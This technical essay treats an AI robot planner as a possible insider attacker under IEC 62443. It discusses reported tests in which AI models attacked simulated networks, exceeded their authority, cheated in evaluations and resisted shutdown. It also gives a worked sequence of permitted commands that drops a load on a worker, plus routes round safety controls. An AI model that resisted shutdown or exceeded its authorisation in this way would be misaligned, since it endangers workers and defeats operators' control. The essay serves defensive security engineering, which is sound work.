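### Behaviour in ordinary work

Most of these agents had been assigned hacking tasks, and some ran without the usual safeguards, whereas a planner's task is to move metal blanks. OpenAI's own tests of more ordinary work point in the opposite direction from AISI's simulation. In browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including getting round controls. The system card, which OpenAI published with the model, also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*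 objects that the launch announcement left out the independent findings of simulated attacks, although the system card included them.

Both sets of results may be right, since they come from different situations. A planner would probably spend most shifts in something like OpenAI's workplace setting. But if protective stops kept it from reaching its production target, its situation would be more like that of the ExploitGym agents with impossible tasks. An integrator could test how the planner responds before commissioning by giving it a target it cannot meet within the rules.

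Serious cases seem to be rare in the records developers have searched. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cyber tests. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as serious. The four incidents are weaker evidence of a model knowingly exceeding its authority than the Hugging Face attack is, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Milder rule-breaking is more common. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

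### Skill on industrial-control targets

A planner that tried to change a safety setting would also need the skill to do it. There are few public measurements of this skill on industrial equipment. AISI's simulated network "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology. The table compares results from Cooling Tower with those from "Zero Energy", a company network with strong defences but no industrial target.

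| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the Cooling Tower network, so AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily mean it was weak against industrial systems. The newer version was the first model to complete the network, according to an AISI post of May 2026 quoted by Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. These scores measure performance across the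 whole attack, not how well a model would do if it started beside the industrial equipment, as the planner does.

Zero Energy comes closer to that starting point. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of one part of the network. A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but still no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The planner in the example cell starts with even more access because it also has an account.

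Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) lists further conditions that made the attack easier. The models' safeguards were off, some Windows protections were disabled, and no security team was watching. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours (about two factory shifts) and $168 per attack, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A planner attempting something similar might send the cloud service many requests unrelated to loading a milling machine, and someone checking its traffic could notice.

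None of these results measures whether a model can alter the settings of a robot's safety controller. That might be much easier than Zero Energy if the planner can find the password, or impossible for software alone if the controller has a key switch.

### Robots and stop commands

No robot planner is known to have attacked its own safety controller. The closest experiment is a robot dog demonstration described in Palisade Research's *Technical Report*. The researchers gave a language model access to the dog's camera and control of its movement, and told it to patrol a room. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down on its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less frequent, but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

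The dog's shutdown depended on something the model could interfere with. In the example cell, the emergency-stop buttons bypass the planner, so it cannot keep the arm moving by refusing to stop. The experiment is more relevant to stops that pass through the planner's computer, such as a "pause" button on a touchscreen. An integrator should not count such a button as a safeguard against the planner.

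Larger experiments have used only software. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for integrators, who would naturally put permanent safety rules in the system prompt.

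Researchers dispute how widely these findings apply. According to BlueDot, researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the behaviour to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that a user prompt telling models to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. It also argues that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

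Robots can also stop too readily. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how short safety phrases injected into a robot's audio channel can make its language model halt the machine when there is no hazard. A model that obeys stop commands may still act earlier to make them less likely. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether agents comply with shutdown requests, does not cover this, because an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score as fully compliant. Similarly, a planner that shortened the minimum distance to people to meet its production target could have obeyed every stop command.

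## How IEC 62443 security levels describe attackers, and where insiders fit

An integrator who accepts that a planner might attack its own cell must also decide how capable an attacker to design for. IEC 62443 expresses this decision as a security level (SL) from 1 to 4, which determines the technical requirements for each zone. The levels rank attackers by strength but don't account for where they start, and the planner's main advantage is that it starts inside the cell.

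### The four levels

IEC 62443 describes the attacker at each level by means, resources, skills and motivation. The table follows the wording of *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* on PERA, a website about the Purdue reference architecture for industrial plants. PERA also lists an SL 0, for zones that need no protection.

| Level | Violation to resist | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
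|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Manufacturers' guides give examples for these short phrases. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* equates low resources with an isolated individual, moderate resources with a hacker group and extended resources with multi-disciplinary teams. It names the nation state as the typical SL 4 attacker.

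The four attributes rise together, so the scale works best for attackers who are strong in all four or weak in all four. Vitek Boden, the Maroochy Shire saboteur, had detailed knowledge of the sewage system, which suggests SL 3 or 4, but he worked alone with a laptop and a radio, which suggests SL 2. The definitions have no rule for rating such a mixture, and an AI planner's profile is at least as uneven.

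SL 3 and SL 4 describe attackers with the same means and skills, who differ only in resources and motivation. If a planner has good technical skills, the choice between these levels depends on its resources and motivation, which are the hardest attributes to assess in software.

SL 1 is easier to apply because it doesn't require intent. *Meaning of the security levels*, by the industrial drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, describes SL 1 in part 4-2 as preventing denial of service caused by "occasional or accidental actions of an entity". A planner that accidentally floods the robot controller with requests fits this description. If a human attacker subverts the planner, engineers can use the attacker's level, but they have no such reference point for a planner that pursues an unauthorised goal of its own.

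### Target, capability and achieved levels

Engineers use the scale in three ways. The target level (SL-T) is the protection that a zone or conduit needs. The capability level (SL-C) is what a component or system can provide when properly configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is what the finished installation actually provides. According to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the asset owner verifies that SL-A meets or exceeds SL-T and adds countermeasures until it does. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019*, the European edition of Part 3-3, defines capability levels and leaves target and achieved levels out of its scope.

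Suppose the example cell's safety controller has a capability level of 3, matching its zone's target. If a technician leaves the factory password in place and writes it in a maintenance note, the achieved level is lower than 3, even though the product's certificate is still correct. A planner that reads the note could exploit that difference by using the password.

A target can also consist of seven values, one for each foundational requirement. EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA's *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023), by four European railway initiatives, shows how to calculate them for signalling systems. Engineers assign each threat to a foundational requirement and give it a level. Each requirement then takes the highest level among its threats:

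SL-T(requirement) = max(SL-T of all threats assigned to it)

The guideline's example result is {1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 3}, in the usual order from identification and authentication to resource availability. The highest value, 3, can serve as a single target for the whole zone. But people told only "SL 3" will not know that the target is just SL 1 for identification and authentication and for timely response to events.

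Requirement SR 1.2 RE 1 in part 3-3 is that the control system can identify each software process and device uniquely. According to EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA, it applies only when the target for identification and authentication is at least 3. The example vector sets a lower target, so the planner could share an identity with other programs on the industrial computer, and an investigator might be unable to tell which program's command changed a setting. The vector's low target for timely response would also make it less likely that anyone noticed the change quickly.

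### Insiders at every level

Guides to IEC 62443 disagree about where insiders belong on the scale:

- PLCnext's *Security Levels*, from the control platform of the manufacturer Phoenix Contact, lists operators and maintainers at SL 1. It has careless staff in mind, with no motivation to do harm.
- Niedermaier (2026), in *IEC 62443 Security Levels*, a teaching document made with AI assistance, puts disgruntled employees at SL 2, beside people who run ready-made hacking tools.
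- The railway guideline rates internal attackers at SL 3, because they have extended knowledge but low resources.
- An online guide for asset owners, *IEC 62443*, associates insider capability with SL 4.
- OT Academy's *Complete Standard Coverage* has insiders at two levels in one table, with the disgruntled employee at SL 2 and inside help among the means of an SL 4 attacker.

These ratings seem to conflict because each guide focuses on a different attribute. A disgruntled employee has little money and few helpers, so emphasising resources leads to a rating of SL 2. A state can afford to recruit someone in the plant, which makes the insider part of the "sophisticated means" at SL 4. Neither approach rates the insider's access separately.

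An attacker's access can matter more than its capability. CISC, the Australian government's centre for critical infrastructure security, warns that inside knowledge and access can lead to far greater harm than outsiders can normally cause. In the example cell, a skilled outsider might need weeks to reach the network where the planner already has an account.

Engineers can classify attackers by position. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) uses eight attributes to define 22 standard types of threat agent for the chip maker Intel. They include both internal and external agents, from industrial spies to untrained employees. All 22 are human, so an engineer who borrowed the method would have to add an entry for a planner.

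IEC 62443's own wording on insiders is in part 1-1, which defines the terms for the series. ISA published its version in 2007, and IEC followed in 2009. A note to the definition of "attack", reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Attack*, a drilling industry glossary entry, describes an inside attack as one that comes from "an entity inside the security perimeter" that is authorised to access system resources but uses them in a way that those who granted the authorisation did not approve. A planner that used its network connection to change the minimum distance to people would meet this description, which does not require the entity to be human or to have any particular motive.

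The separate definition of "insider" is narrower. IADC Lexicon's *Insider* reproduces it as a "trusted" person, employee, contractor or supplier with information that the public does not generally have. This could cover the company that runs the cloud model, arguably a supplier, but hardly the model itself. The 2007 text, as quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Mitigation Controls*, defines an outsider as a person or group not trusted with inside access. A planner therefore fits neither definition, even though it can carry out an inside attack.

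The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has the same split in its definitions of *insider*. One definition, which NIST attributes to publications including its guide to operational technology security, refers to an "entity" inside the perimeter, while another begins with "Any person".

Other passages in part 1-1 are broad enough to cover a planner. Under the 2007 definition in IADC Lexicon, a security violation can result from "the actions of a well-meaning insider". One of several definitions of security refers to keeping out unauthorised "persons and systems". In the introduction to part 1-1, ISA (2007) counts "intentional or unintentional interference" with a control system's intended operation as a security matter. An engineer can cite these passages to justify including the planner in a security assessment, but they do not require it.

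The wording is unlikely to have changed recently. Catalogue copies from spring 2026 still list the 2009 first edition of part 1-1 as published, and show IEC (2013) as the latest edition of part 3-3 and IEC (2020) as the first edition of part 3-2. IEC has been more active on neighbouring texts, including a new part 1-6 on industrial devices that depend on internet and cloud services (IEC, 2025). It covers how asset owners set target levels and draw zones for such functions, so it is relevant to a planner whose model runs in the cloud.

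In Europe, the draft amendment to part 4-2 would also change which component requirements belong to which level, judging by CENELEC's table of contents. Slides from 2025, hosted by the engineering association IEEE, list parts 3-2 and 3-3 in connection with planned harmonisation to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Harmonisation could give the levels more legal weight without changing the attackers they describe.

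### The risk assessment in part 3-2

Part 3-2 is where engineers decide which attackers to consider and derive the target levels. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk*, a white paper from the body introduced earlier as ISAGCA, condenses the procedure into five major steps. Public summaries of the standard itself describe seven groups of requirements. In the example cell, they would work as follows:

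1. *Define the system.* Engineers draw its boundary and identify every access point. They have to decide whether the cloud model is inside the boundary. The access points include the link to the cloud, and the production software and maintenance notes from which the planner takes its prompt.
2. *Make an initial risk assessment.* Engineers estimate the worst outcome if someone compromised the system. For this cell, it is the death of the worker by the pallet.
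3. *Divide the system into zones and conduits.* Safety-related equipment belongs in a separate zone. If separation is impossible, engineers must treat the whole zone as safety-related. The safety controller would therefore be in one zone, and the planner's computer in another.
4. *Compare the initial risk with the tolerable risk.* A possible death will normally exceed what the factory tolerates, so a detailed assessment follows.
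5. *Assess each zone and conduit in detail.* This is where engineers list the threats and set the target level.
6. *Document the results.* The specification must describe the threat environment, including emerging threats.
7. *Obtain the asset owner's approval.* Managers with authority over the process have to accept the remaining risk, because the technical experts usually cannot do so themselves.

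The detailed assessment begins with a list of threats. For each one, engineers record the threat source, its capability, the possible threat vectors (routes of attack) and the assets it could affect. The table compares a conventional entry with one for the planner.

| What engineers record | An outside criminal | The planner |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | A gang seeking a ransom | The planner, pursuing an end that its operators did not authorise |
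| Capability | General hacking skill and no knowledge of the cell | A valid account on the robot controller, access to camera images and maintenance notes, and unmeasured skill with safety controllers |
| Threat vector | Remote access to the factory network, then the industrial computer | The industrial computer's connection to the safety controller's configuration port, with a password from a note |
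| Affected assets | The industrial computer and the robot controller | The safety controller's speed limit and minimum distance to people |

The planner needs a second entry for harm it can do with permitted commands, without using a password or configuration port. The threat vector for this entry is the planner's ordinary account, and the affected asset is the arm, perhaps carrying a part with a sharp edge.

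The planner fits into all four fields, and its position inside the cell appears under "threat vector". Part 3-2 can therefore represent something the security levels leave out. But engineers have to think of the entry themselves. They usually draw on government warnings, industry reports and published threat catalogues. EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA mention several such catalogues and allow engineers to add missing threats. They describe an attacker as "a person or a group/organisation", so a team that followed this description literally would leave the planner out.

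After listing the threats, engineers look for vulnerabilities, such as the configuration port on a shared network. They then determine the worst consequence of each threat and how likely it is before any countermeasures, which gives the unmitigated risk. They also set the target level at this stage. Next, they consider the existing countermeasures and reassess the likelihood and impact. If the remaining risk is too high, they must add countermeasures, unless the owner accepts or transfers the risk.

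The entry for the planner changes how engineers should rate the existing countermeasures. A firewall between the factory and the internet lowers the risk from the criminal, but not from a planner already behind it. A key switch on the safety controller lowers both risks. If engineers assess only the criminal, they may conclude that the firewall is enough and never install the switch.

Likelihood is the hardest value to estimate for a planner. No planner is known to have attacked its own safety controller, but agents in other settings have exceeded their authority in a measurable share of tests. Schneider Electric publishes an example matrix that derives a security level from impact and likelihood. For a "critical" impact, the level is SL 1 if the likelihood is "remote", SL 2 if "unlikely", SL 3 if "possible" and SL 4 if "likely" or "certain". Two careful engineers could rate the same planner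 "remote" and "possible", and the cell would get much weaker protection under the first rating (SL 1) than under the second (SL 3).

### Rating the planner

Engineers who want to place the planner on the scale have to interpret each of the four attributes for software.

The planner's *means* depend on the tools the integrator has connected. They are simple if it can only send robot commands and read notes, but may be sophisticated if it can write and run programs on the industrial computer. Simple means may be enough, because logging in with a password from a maintenance note takes no technical ingenuity.

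The planner's *skills* may be high, judging by newer models' attacks on simulated networks, although nobody has published a test on a robot's safety controller. The planner may also learn something about this cell from its prompt.

*Resources* usually mean money, people and equipment. A planner owns none of these, but it can use whatever its account can access, such as processing time on the industrial computer and requests to the cloud service. The attacks on simulated networks cost a few hundred dollars each in computing, so a planner might have adequate resources even if no one meant to provide them. It would have more resources if the same planner ran in many cells and the copies could communicate, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

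*Motivation* may have no meaning for a planner. The attribute is probably meant to predict how much effort and risk an attacker will accept before giving up. Engineers could leave it out or replace it with something they can observe, such as how many times the planner tries another route after the robot controller rejects a command. If they instead enter "none", even a highly skilled planner looks like the careless operator whom PLCnext places at SL 1.

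The railway guideline can be used to rate uneven profiles because it uses only knowledge and resources. Its grid, which it attributes to IEC 62443, has three grades of each. The table below uses the levels from that grid, with descriptions for the planner.

| Knowledge | Low resources: its own account | Moderate resources: it can also run code and call the cloud model freely | Extended resources: many copies work together |
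|---|---|---|---|
| General: product information from training | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Specific: notes and prompts from this cell | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Extended: full documentation, including the safety program | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

Only the weakest combination stays at SL 2, which Niedermaier recommends as a baseline for most industrial environments. The planner in the example cell reads maintenance notes, so its knowledge is probably specific, which puts it at SL 3 even with low resources. Listing the planner as an attacker would raise the maximum target one level above the baseline and add requirements such as unique identification of software processes. An integrator could lower the rating by changing the cell. Filtering the maintenance notes would reduce the planner's knowledge, and removing its ability to run code would reduce its resources.

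The rating affects the maximum target level only if the planner is among the strongest attackers on the list. EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA take the highest knowledge and the highest resources of any attacker they consider, and use them to look up the maximum target level in the grid. If the list already includes a state attacker, the maximum is SL 4, and adding the planner does not change it.

The method can also produce a higher level than any single attacker would justify. Suppose the planner has extended knowledge and low resources, which gives SL 3. The guideline rates political activists as having general knowledge and moderate resources, which also gives SL 3. If engineers take the highest knowledge rating and the highest resources rating separately, as the guideline's wording suggests, they combine the planner's knowledge with the activists' resources and get SL 4. That level is excessive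 if the planner and the activists act independently, but reasonable if the activists could subvert the planner through prompt injection and so use its knowledge.

The guideline takes location into account in one place, where it subtracts one level from a threat if nobody can attack the zone remotely and an attacker would have to enter it physically. The example cell probably would not qualify because of its cloud link, but a cell with the model on a local computer might. The deduction makes sense for outsiders, who would have to get past a locked door, but not for a planner in that cell, which would already be inside and no weaker.

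Engineers may exclude the planner as an attacker, perhaps because it performed well in trials. The guideline requires them to re-examine any such exclusion periodically or be ready to deal with the attacker later. If the planner depends on a cloud model, a sensible time to re-examine the exclusion would be whenever the provider changes the model.

### Basing levels on consequences

To avoid these difficulties, some critics would define levels by the harm an attack could cause. PERA argues that attacker-based levels make it hard for a company to compare cybersecurity with the other risks it has to pay to reduce. In a teaching module, PERA adds that attacker-based levels require plant operators to guess who will attack them, and calls the approach "academically elegant but practically useless in the field".

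PERA describes an alternative that it says many companies use. SL 1 means a mild inconvenience, SL 2 means effects on production such as more scrap, SL 3 means halted production or damaged equipment, and SL 4 means a risk of death or the destruction of major equipment. A company can estimate the cost of each outcome and decide how much to spend on preventing it.

The example cell is easy to rate on this scale. It is at SL 4 because the arm could kill the worker, and nobody has to decide whether a planner has motives. The critics are right that the worker's danger does not depend on the attacker's type. But the cell would also be at SL 4 if the robot repeated a fixed path and had no planner, so engineers could not use the scale to show what changes when they install a planner, or to choose between a firewall and a key switch.

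Defenders of part 3-2 can reply that it already weighs consequences. The introduction to ISA (2020) lists consequences among the factors that determine risk, along with threats, their likelihood and vulnerabilities. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance explains that the initial assessment assumes a threat likelihood of one, so engineers do not need to guess who might attack at that stage, and the initial target levels reflect how bad the outcome would be. Even the 2007 definitions base a security level on an assessment of risk for the zone or conduit and do not mention a type of attacker.

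The reply is convincing for the initial assessment. But the detailed assessment considers likelihood again, so engineers face the difficult task of estimating how often a planner will exceed its authority. Under Schneider Electric's matrix, for example, an engineer who considers this remote can still set a low target security level even if someone could die.

The railway guideline combines both approaches. The impact of a threat determines its initial level, and the strongest attacker under consideration sets an upper limit. Suppose a possible death gives the planner's threat an initial level of 4. The target falls to 2 if the engineers have listed only attackers who justify SL 2, but only to 3 if they add the planner at SL 3. Leaving the planner off the list would therefore lower the protection, even if the engineers judged the consequences correctly.

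However engineers arrive at the security level, it mainly determines how many requirements they should apply and how demanding these should be. Some of those requirements keep out people without valid access, which a planner has. For internal attackers, EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA state that "the standard approach does not apply" because some IEC 62443 measures no longer work against someone who can easily obtain access. They still assign such attackers SL 3, but say that engineers must treat them differently. For the planner in the example cell, stronger authentication would mostly confirm that a harmful command had come from the right account. A higher level helps against the planner only through requirements that limit what an authenticated user can do.

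## What IEC 62443 use control can forbid a planner to do

Most of the limits that IEC 62443 places on authenticated users fall under its second foundational requirement, use control. Use control can stop the planner in the example cell from changing the safety settings, as long as the equipment meets SL 2 or higher and the planner has no other account it can use. It offers much less protection against harm that the planner causes with commands it is allowed to send.

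### The planner as a user

Part 4-2 counts software as a user, so least privilege applies to the planner. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), the American edition, defines least privilege as giving users the fewest privileges consistent with their duties. The definitions also let an asset owner declare an entity untrusted, or trust it for one function only. A factory could therefore trust the planner to choose waypoints but not to change settings, without having to show that the planner was hostile.

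The table lists the requirements that matter most here. Part 3-3 labels its system requirements SR, and part 4-2 gives the matching component requirements the same numbers with the label CR. A requirement enhancement (RE) strengthens a base requirement. Each entry in the table first applies at the same security level in both parts.

| Requirement | What the equipment must support | From |
|---|---|---|
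| SR 1.2 and CR 1.2 | Identification and authentication of software processes and devices | SL 2 |
| SR 1.2 RE 1 and CR 1.2 RE 1 | A unique identity for each of them | SL 3 |
| SR 2.1 and CR 2.1 | Enforcement of users' authorisations | SL 1 |
| SR 2.1 RE 1 and CR 2.1 RE 1 | The same enforcement for all users, including software | SL 2 |
| SR 2.1 RE 2 and CR 2.1 RE 2 | Roles whose permissions an authorised person can define and change | SL 2 |
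| SR 2.1 RE 3 and CR 2.1 RE 3 | A supervisor's manual override, for a set time or sequence of events | SL 3 |
| SR 2.1 RE 4 and CR 2.1 RE 4 | Dual approval of actions that could seriously affect the process | SL 4 |

SR 1.2 in one part requires the control system to be able to verify which software is connecting, while CR 1.2 in the other requires a component to be able to prove its own identity to others. In the example cell, the planner software might present a digital certificate, which the robot controller would verify before looking up the planner's permissions.

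*The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a paper from ISASecure, the certification programme for the series, warns that below SL 2 there is no authorisation enforcement for software processes and devices. A robot controller built to SL 1 could check every technician's permissions and still execute commands from any program that connects to it. If another machine in the cell, such as a milling machine, has a control that meets only SL 1, a carefully defined role for the planner on the robot controller does not limit which commands the planner can send to that machine.

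ISASecure's paper interprets the standard and may not represent the views of the committee that wrote it. Its summary also slightly overstates what SL 2 requires, saying that this level distinguishes individual non-human users. Outside wireless networks, the standard requires unique identities for software only at SL 3 and above.

Two of the enhancements are loosely worded about software. RE 2 requires adjustable roles for "all human users", and only a note adds that it should apply to software processes too. A supplier could read this as permission to give software accounts one fixed set of privileges. Part 3-3 limits the supervisor override to the authorisations of human users, but part 4-2 does not specify whose privileges it raises, so an integrator should check that an override at the operator's panel leaves the planner's role unchanged.

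Some of this wording may change in Europe, because CENELEC's draft amendment to part 4-2 would modify CR 2.1 and the description of use control. A catalogue entry for the draft, CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), gives a publication date of August 2027.

### Other people's accounts

A safety controller grants permissions by account, so a planner that logs in with a technician's password gets the technician's permissions. Restricting the planner's own role cannot prevent this.

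A second proof of identity can stop a planner from logging in as a technician if the planner cannot obtain it, as with a token in the technician's pocket. Part 4-2 requires a component at SL 3 to support multifactor authentication for all human access, but part 3-3 requires it at SL 3 only for access through untrusted networks, and on every network at SL 4. If an integrator works from part 3-3 alone and regards the cell's network as trusted, the safety controller's configuration port could meet SL 3 with only a password.

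An operator might also start the planner from their own session, so that it runs under their identity. ISA allows for applications that run "in the context of a human user", and accepts that the person's authentication may form part of the application's. But an AI planner can keep choosing actions for hours after the operator has left. With the operator's permissions, it may be able to reset a stop that only a person at the cell should reset. A separate account for the planner avoids this and makes its commands easier to find in the log.

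Even a unique identity reveals little about the model behind it. The certificate belongs to the program on the industrial computer, so if the cloud provider replaces the model, the new one gets the same account and permissions. The integrator could configure the planner software to report the model's version, and suspend the account after a change until someone has repeated the trials. This would depend on the provider reporting the version honestly.

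From SL 3, a component must be able to limit the number of simultaneous sessions per user, which could stop a second copy of the planner from connecting. At SL 4, it must also support expiry dates for passwords, whether software or people use them.

### Permissions for the example cell

Under IEC 62443, asset owners and integrators decide what each user may do. The table shows one reasonable set of permissions for the planner. "Speed override" means scaling the arm's programmed speed up or down, and "program upload" means loading new code into the robot controller.

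| Action | Planner's permission | At SL 2, the equipment must be able to | At SL 4, it must also be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send motion goals | Yes | Accept them under the planner's role | – (routine moves need no second approval) |
| Change the speed override | Yes, up to a ceiling | Accept the change, while a separate range check enforces the ceiling | Require two approvals to raise the ceiling |
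| Change the tool | Yes, if the integrator has approved the tool | Accept tool changes under the planner's role | Require two approvals for an unfamiliar tool |
| Upload a program | No | Refuse the planner | Require two approvals for a technician's upload |
| Change safety parameters | No | Refuse the planner | Require two approvals for a technician's change |
| Restart after a protective stop | No | Refuse the planner and leave the reset to a person | Require two approvals, if the owner considers a restart serious enough |

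The table has no columns for SL 1 and SL 3 because each level affects every row in the same way. At SL 1, the equipment does not have to check the planner's permissions for any of the six actions. SL 3 adds the planner's unique identity and the supervisor override.

ISA's guidance on CR 2.1 supports the three refusals. It recommends that only "qualified and authorized individuals" use components to initiate changes, including upgrades and modifications. This is not a requirement, but it would be hard to argue that a planner is a qualified individual.

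Program upload needs care because some planners write code. A planner might generate a short script and send it to the robot controller, which runs it without a separate installation. Part 4-2 calls such a script mobile code. From SL 2, a component must be able to check that mobile code is authentic before running it. A script that the planner wrote and signed would pass, because the check covers only where the code came from and whether anyone has altered it. It is safer to refuse scripts from the planner and accept only a fixed list of commands.

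The table assumes that the robot controller can separate these six permissions. Part 4-2 requires components to offer enough granularity for least privilege, but a note makes the granularity depend on the type of device. If a controller has a single "programmer" role that covers both motion goals and program uploads, the integrator cannot grant one without the other. A small gateway between the industrial computer and the robot controller could then filter the traffic as a compensating countermeasure, provided it is the only path between them.

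A controller certified to SL 4 could still give the planner an administrator's role, so someone has to check the permissions in the finished cell. ISA suggests testing use control by attempting access with an unauthorised account. An integrator could log in as the planner, try each of the three forbidden actions and confirm that the equipment blocks and records them. The test should also cover the safety controller and take place while the cell is out of production.

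According to Rockwell Automation's product manual *Security Requirements for IEC 62443-4-2*, restricting who may lock and unlock the safety program on the company's safety controllers "may be required based on system design, threat model, and risk assessment". Listing the planner as a threat gives engineers a reason to configure the restriction.

### Permitted commands with a harmful result

Suppose that the integrator has set every permission correctly. The planner then sends the following commands:

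1. Close the gripper on a 12-kilogram metal blank.
2. Raise the blank to a height of 2.2 metres.
3. Move it, below the monitored speed limit, to a point above the strip of floor that the worker crosses to reach the pallet.
4. Pause the task because the milling machine is still cutting.
5. Open the gripper.

Between the fourth and fifth commands, the worker walks in to swap the pallet. The scanner detects the worker, and the safety controller prevents the arm from moving. But the arm is already stationary, with the blank overhead. Unless the integrator has included the gripper in the safety stop, the fifth command drops the blank on the worker.

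The planner is permitted to send each of these commands and sends each one many times a shift. The robot controller checks that the command comes from the planner's account and that the planner's role includes it, and both checks pass every time. Opening the gripper is harmless above the stacking table and potentially fatal above a person, but the same permission covers both. The commands would also look the same whether the planner sent them because of an error, subversion or an unauthorised goal.

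A conventional robot could have the same accident, but the integrator can examine its one fixed route before production starts. A planner composes new routes as the scene changes, so no one has examined most of them. Five kinds of command can form 5^10, or nearly ten million, sequences of ten commands, before counting the different positions each command could specify.

Forbidding dangerous states is more practical than forbidding dangerous sequences. The rule "no load above the walkway" covers every sequence that would put one there. To apply it, a device must remember or sense whether the gripper is holding something, and compare each new target with a map of the cell. ISA mentions "rule-based policies", along with identity-based and role-based ones, as ways to control use, so such a rule could fit within use control, but nothing in CR 2.1 or its enhancements requires one. The device must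 also sit outside the planner's control and have its own load sensor, because otherwise the planner could get around the rule by falsely reporting that the gripper is empty.

Rules about states protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen. For example, the planner could stack finished parts so that the pile stands while the arm is working but topples when the worker removes the top part. Every position would be within the stacking area, and no load would cross the walkway. The integrator would need another rule for the shape of the pile, and probably a camera to enforce it.

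### Other requirements that might catch the sequence

*Input validation* (SR 3.5 and CR 3.5), which applies at every security level, does not close this gap by itself. It requires components to check the syntax, length and content of inputs that directly affect their actions. A robot controller that did so would reject a waypoint containing letters where a number belongs, or one 50 metres away. It would accept the waypoint above the walkway, because that is a valid position within the arm's reach. According to ISA's guidance, the requirement does not address human error, such as entering a legitimate number outside the expected range. An integrator could exclude the space above the walkway from the valid range. This rule is simpler than one that depends on the load, but it would also force the empty gripper to take a longer route.

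*Deterministic output* (SR 3.6 and CR 3.6) requires a component to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if it cannot maintain normal operation. Despite the name, it does not require the planner to produce the same plan every time from the same scene, which would be difficult for a language model. In the case of the falling blank, every component operates normally, so the requirement has no effect.

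*Least functionality* (SR 7.7 and CR 7.7) restricts equipment to the functions it needs. It justifies switching off the safety controller's configuration port between service visits and removing the program-upload service from the planner's side of the network. These measures help against a planner that tries to get around its permissions. They cannot remove the lifting, moving and gripping that caused the accident, because the cell needs those functions.

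*Audit logs* are more useful, though mainly after the event. From SL 1, components must be able to record security-relevant events such as access decisions, request errors and configuration changes, with the time, source and result of each. A planner that tries to change a safety parameter should leave a record. The five commands above might not, because they involve no error or configuration change, so an integrator who wants them logged should ask for that. With a full record of commands and positions, an engineer could look for times when a load crossed the empty walkway and correct the problem before someone was hurt.

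How useful the log is as evidence of what software did depends on the security level (SL). From SL 2, components must protect logs from unauthorised changes and synchronise their clocks. ISASecure considers that protected logs, individual identities and enforced roles together make components more resilient to authorised users who try to exceed their authority. But up to SL 3, a component need only be able to establish whether a given human took a particular action, and the equivalent requirement for software applies only at SL 4.

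This is one of only six additions that part 4-2 makes between SL 3 and SL 4, according to ISASecure's count. ISA's text shows what they are:

- dual approval
- proof of which software process took an action
- expiry of software passwords
- protection of the time source
- logs on media that hardware makes impossible to overwrite
- tests of security functions during normal operation

At least the first three are directly useful against a planner, but a cell with a target of SL 3, the planner's probable rating under the railway guideline, would not have to include any of them. An integrator can require dual approval, proof of software actions and protection of the time source by setting a target of SL 4 for use control alone. Non-overwritable logs belong to system integrity, so requiring them would take a target of SL 4 there as well.

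### Dual approval and the number of requests

Dual approval is the only one of these requirements that could let a person judge an action before the arm moves. ISA reserves it for actions that need a very high level of confidence, such as changing a set point in a critical industrial process. Requiring it for everything the planner does would be unworkable. If the cell makes 400 parts in an eight-hour shift and each part takes six motion goals, the planner sends 2,400 goals, or one every 12 seconds.

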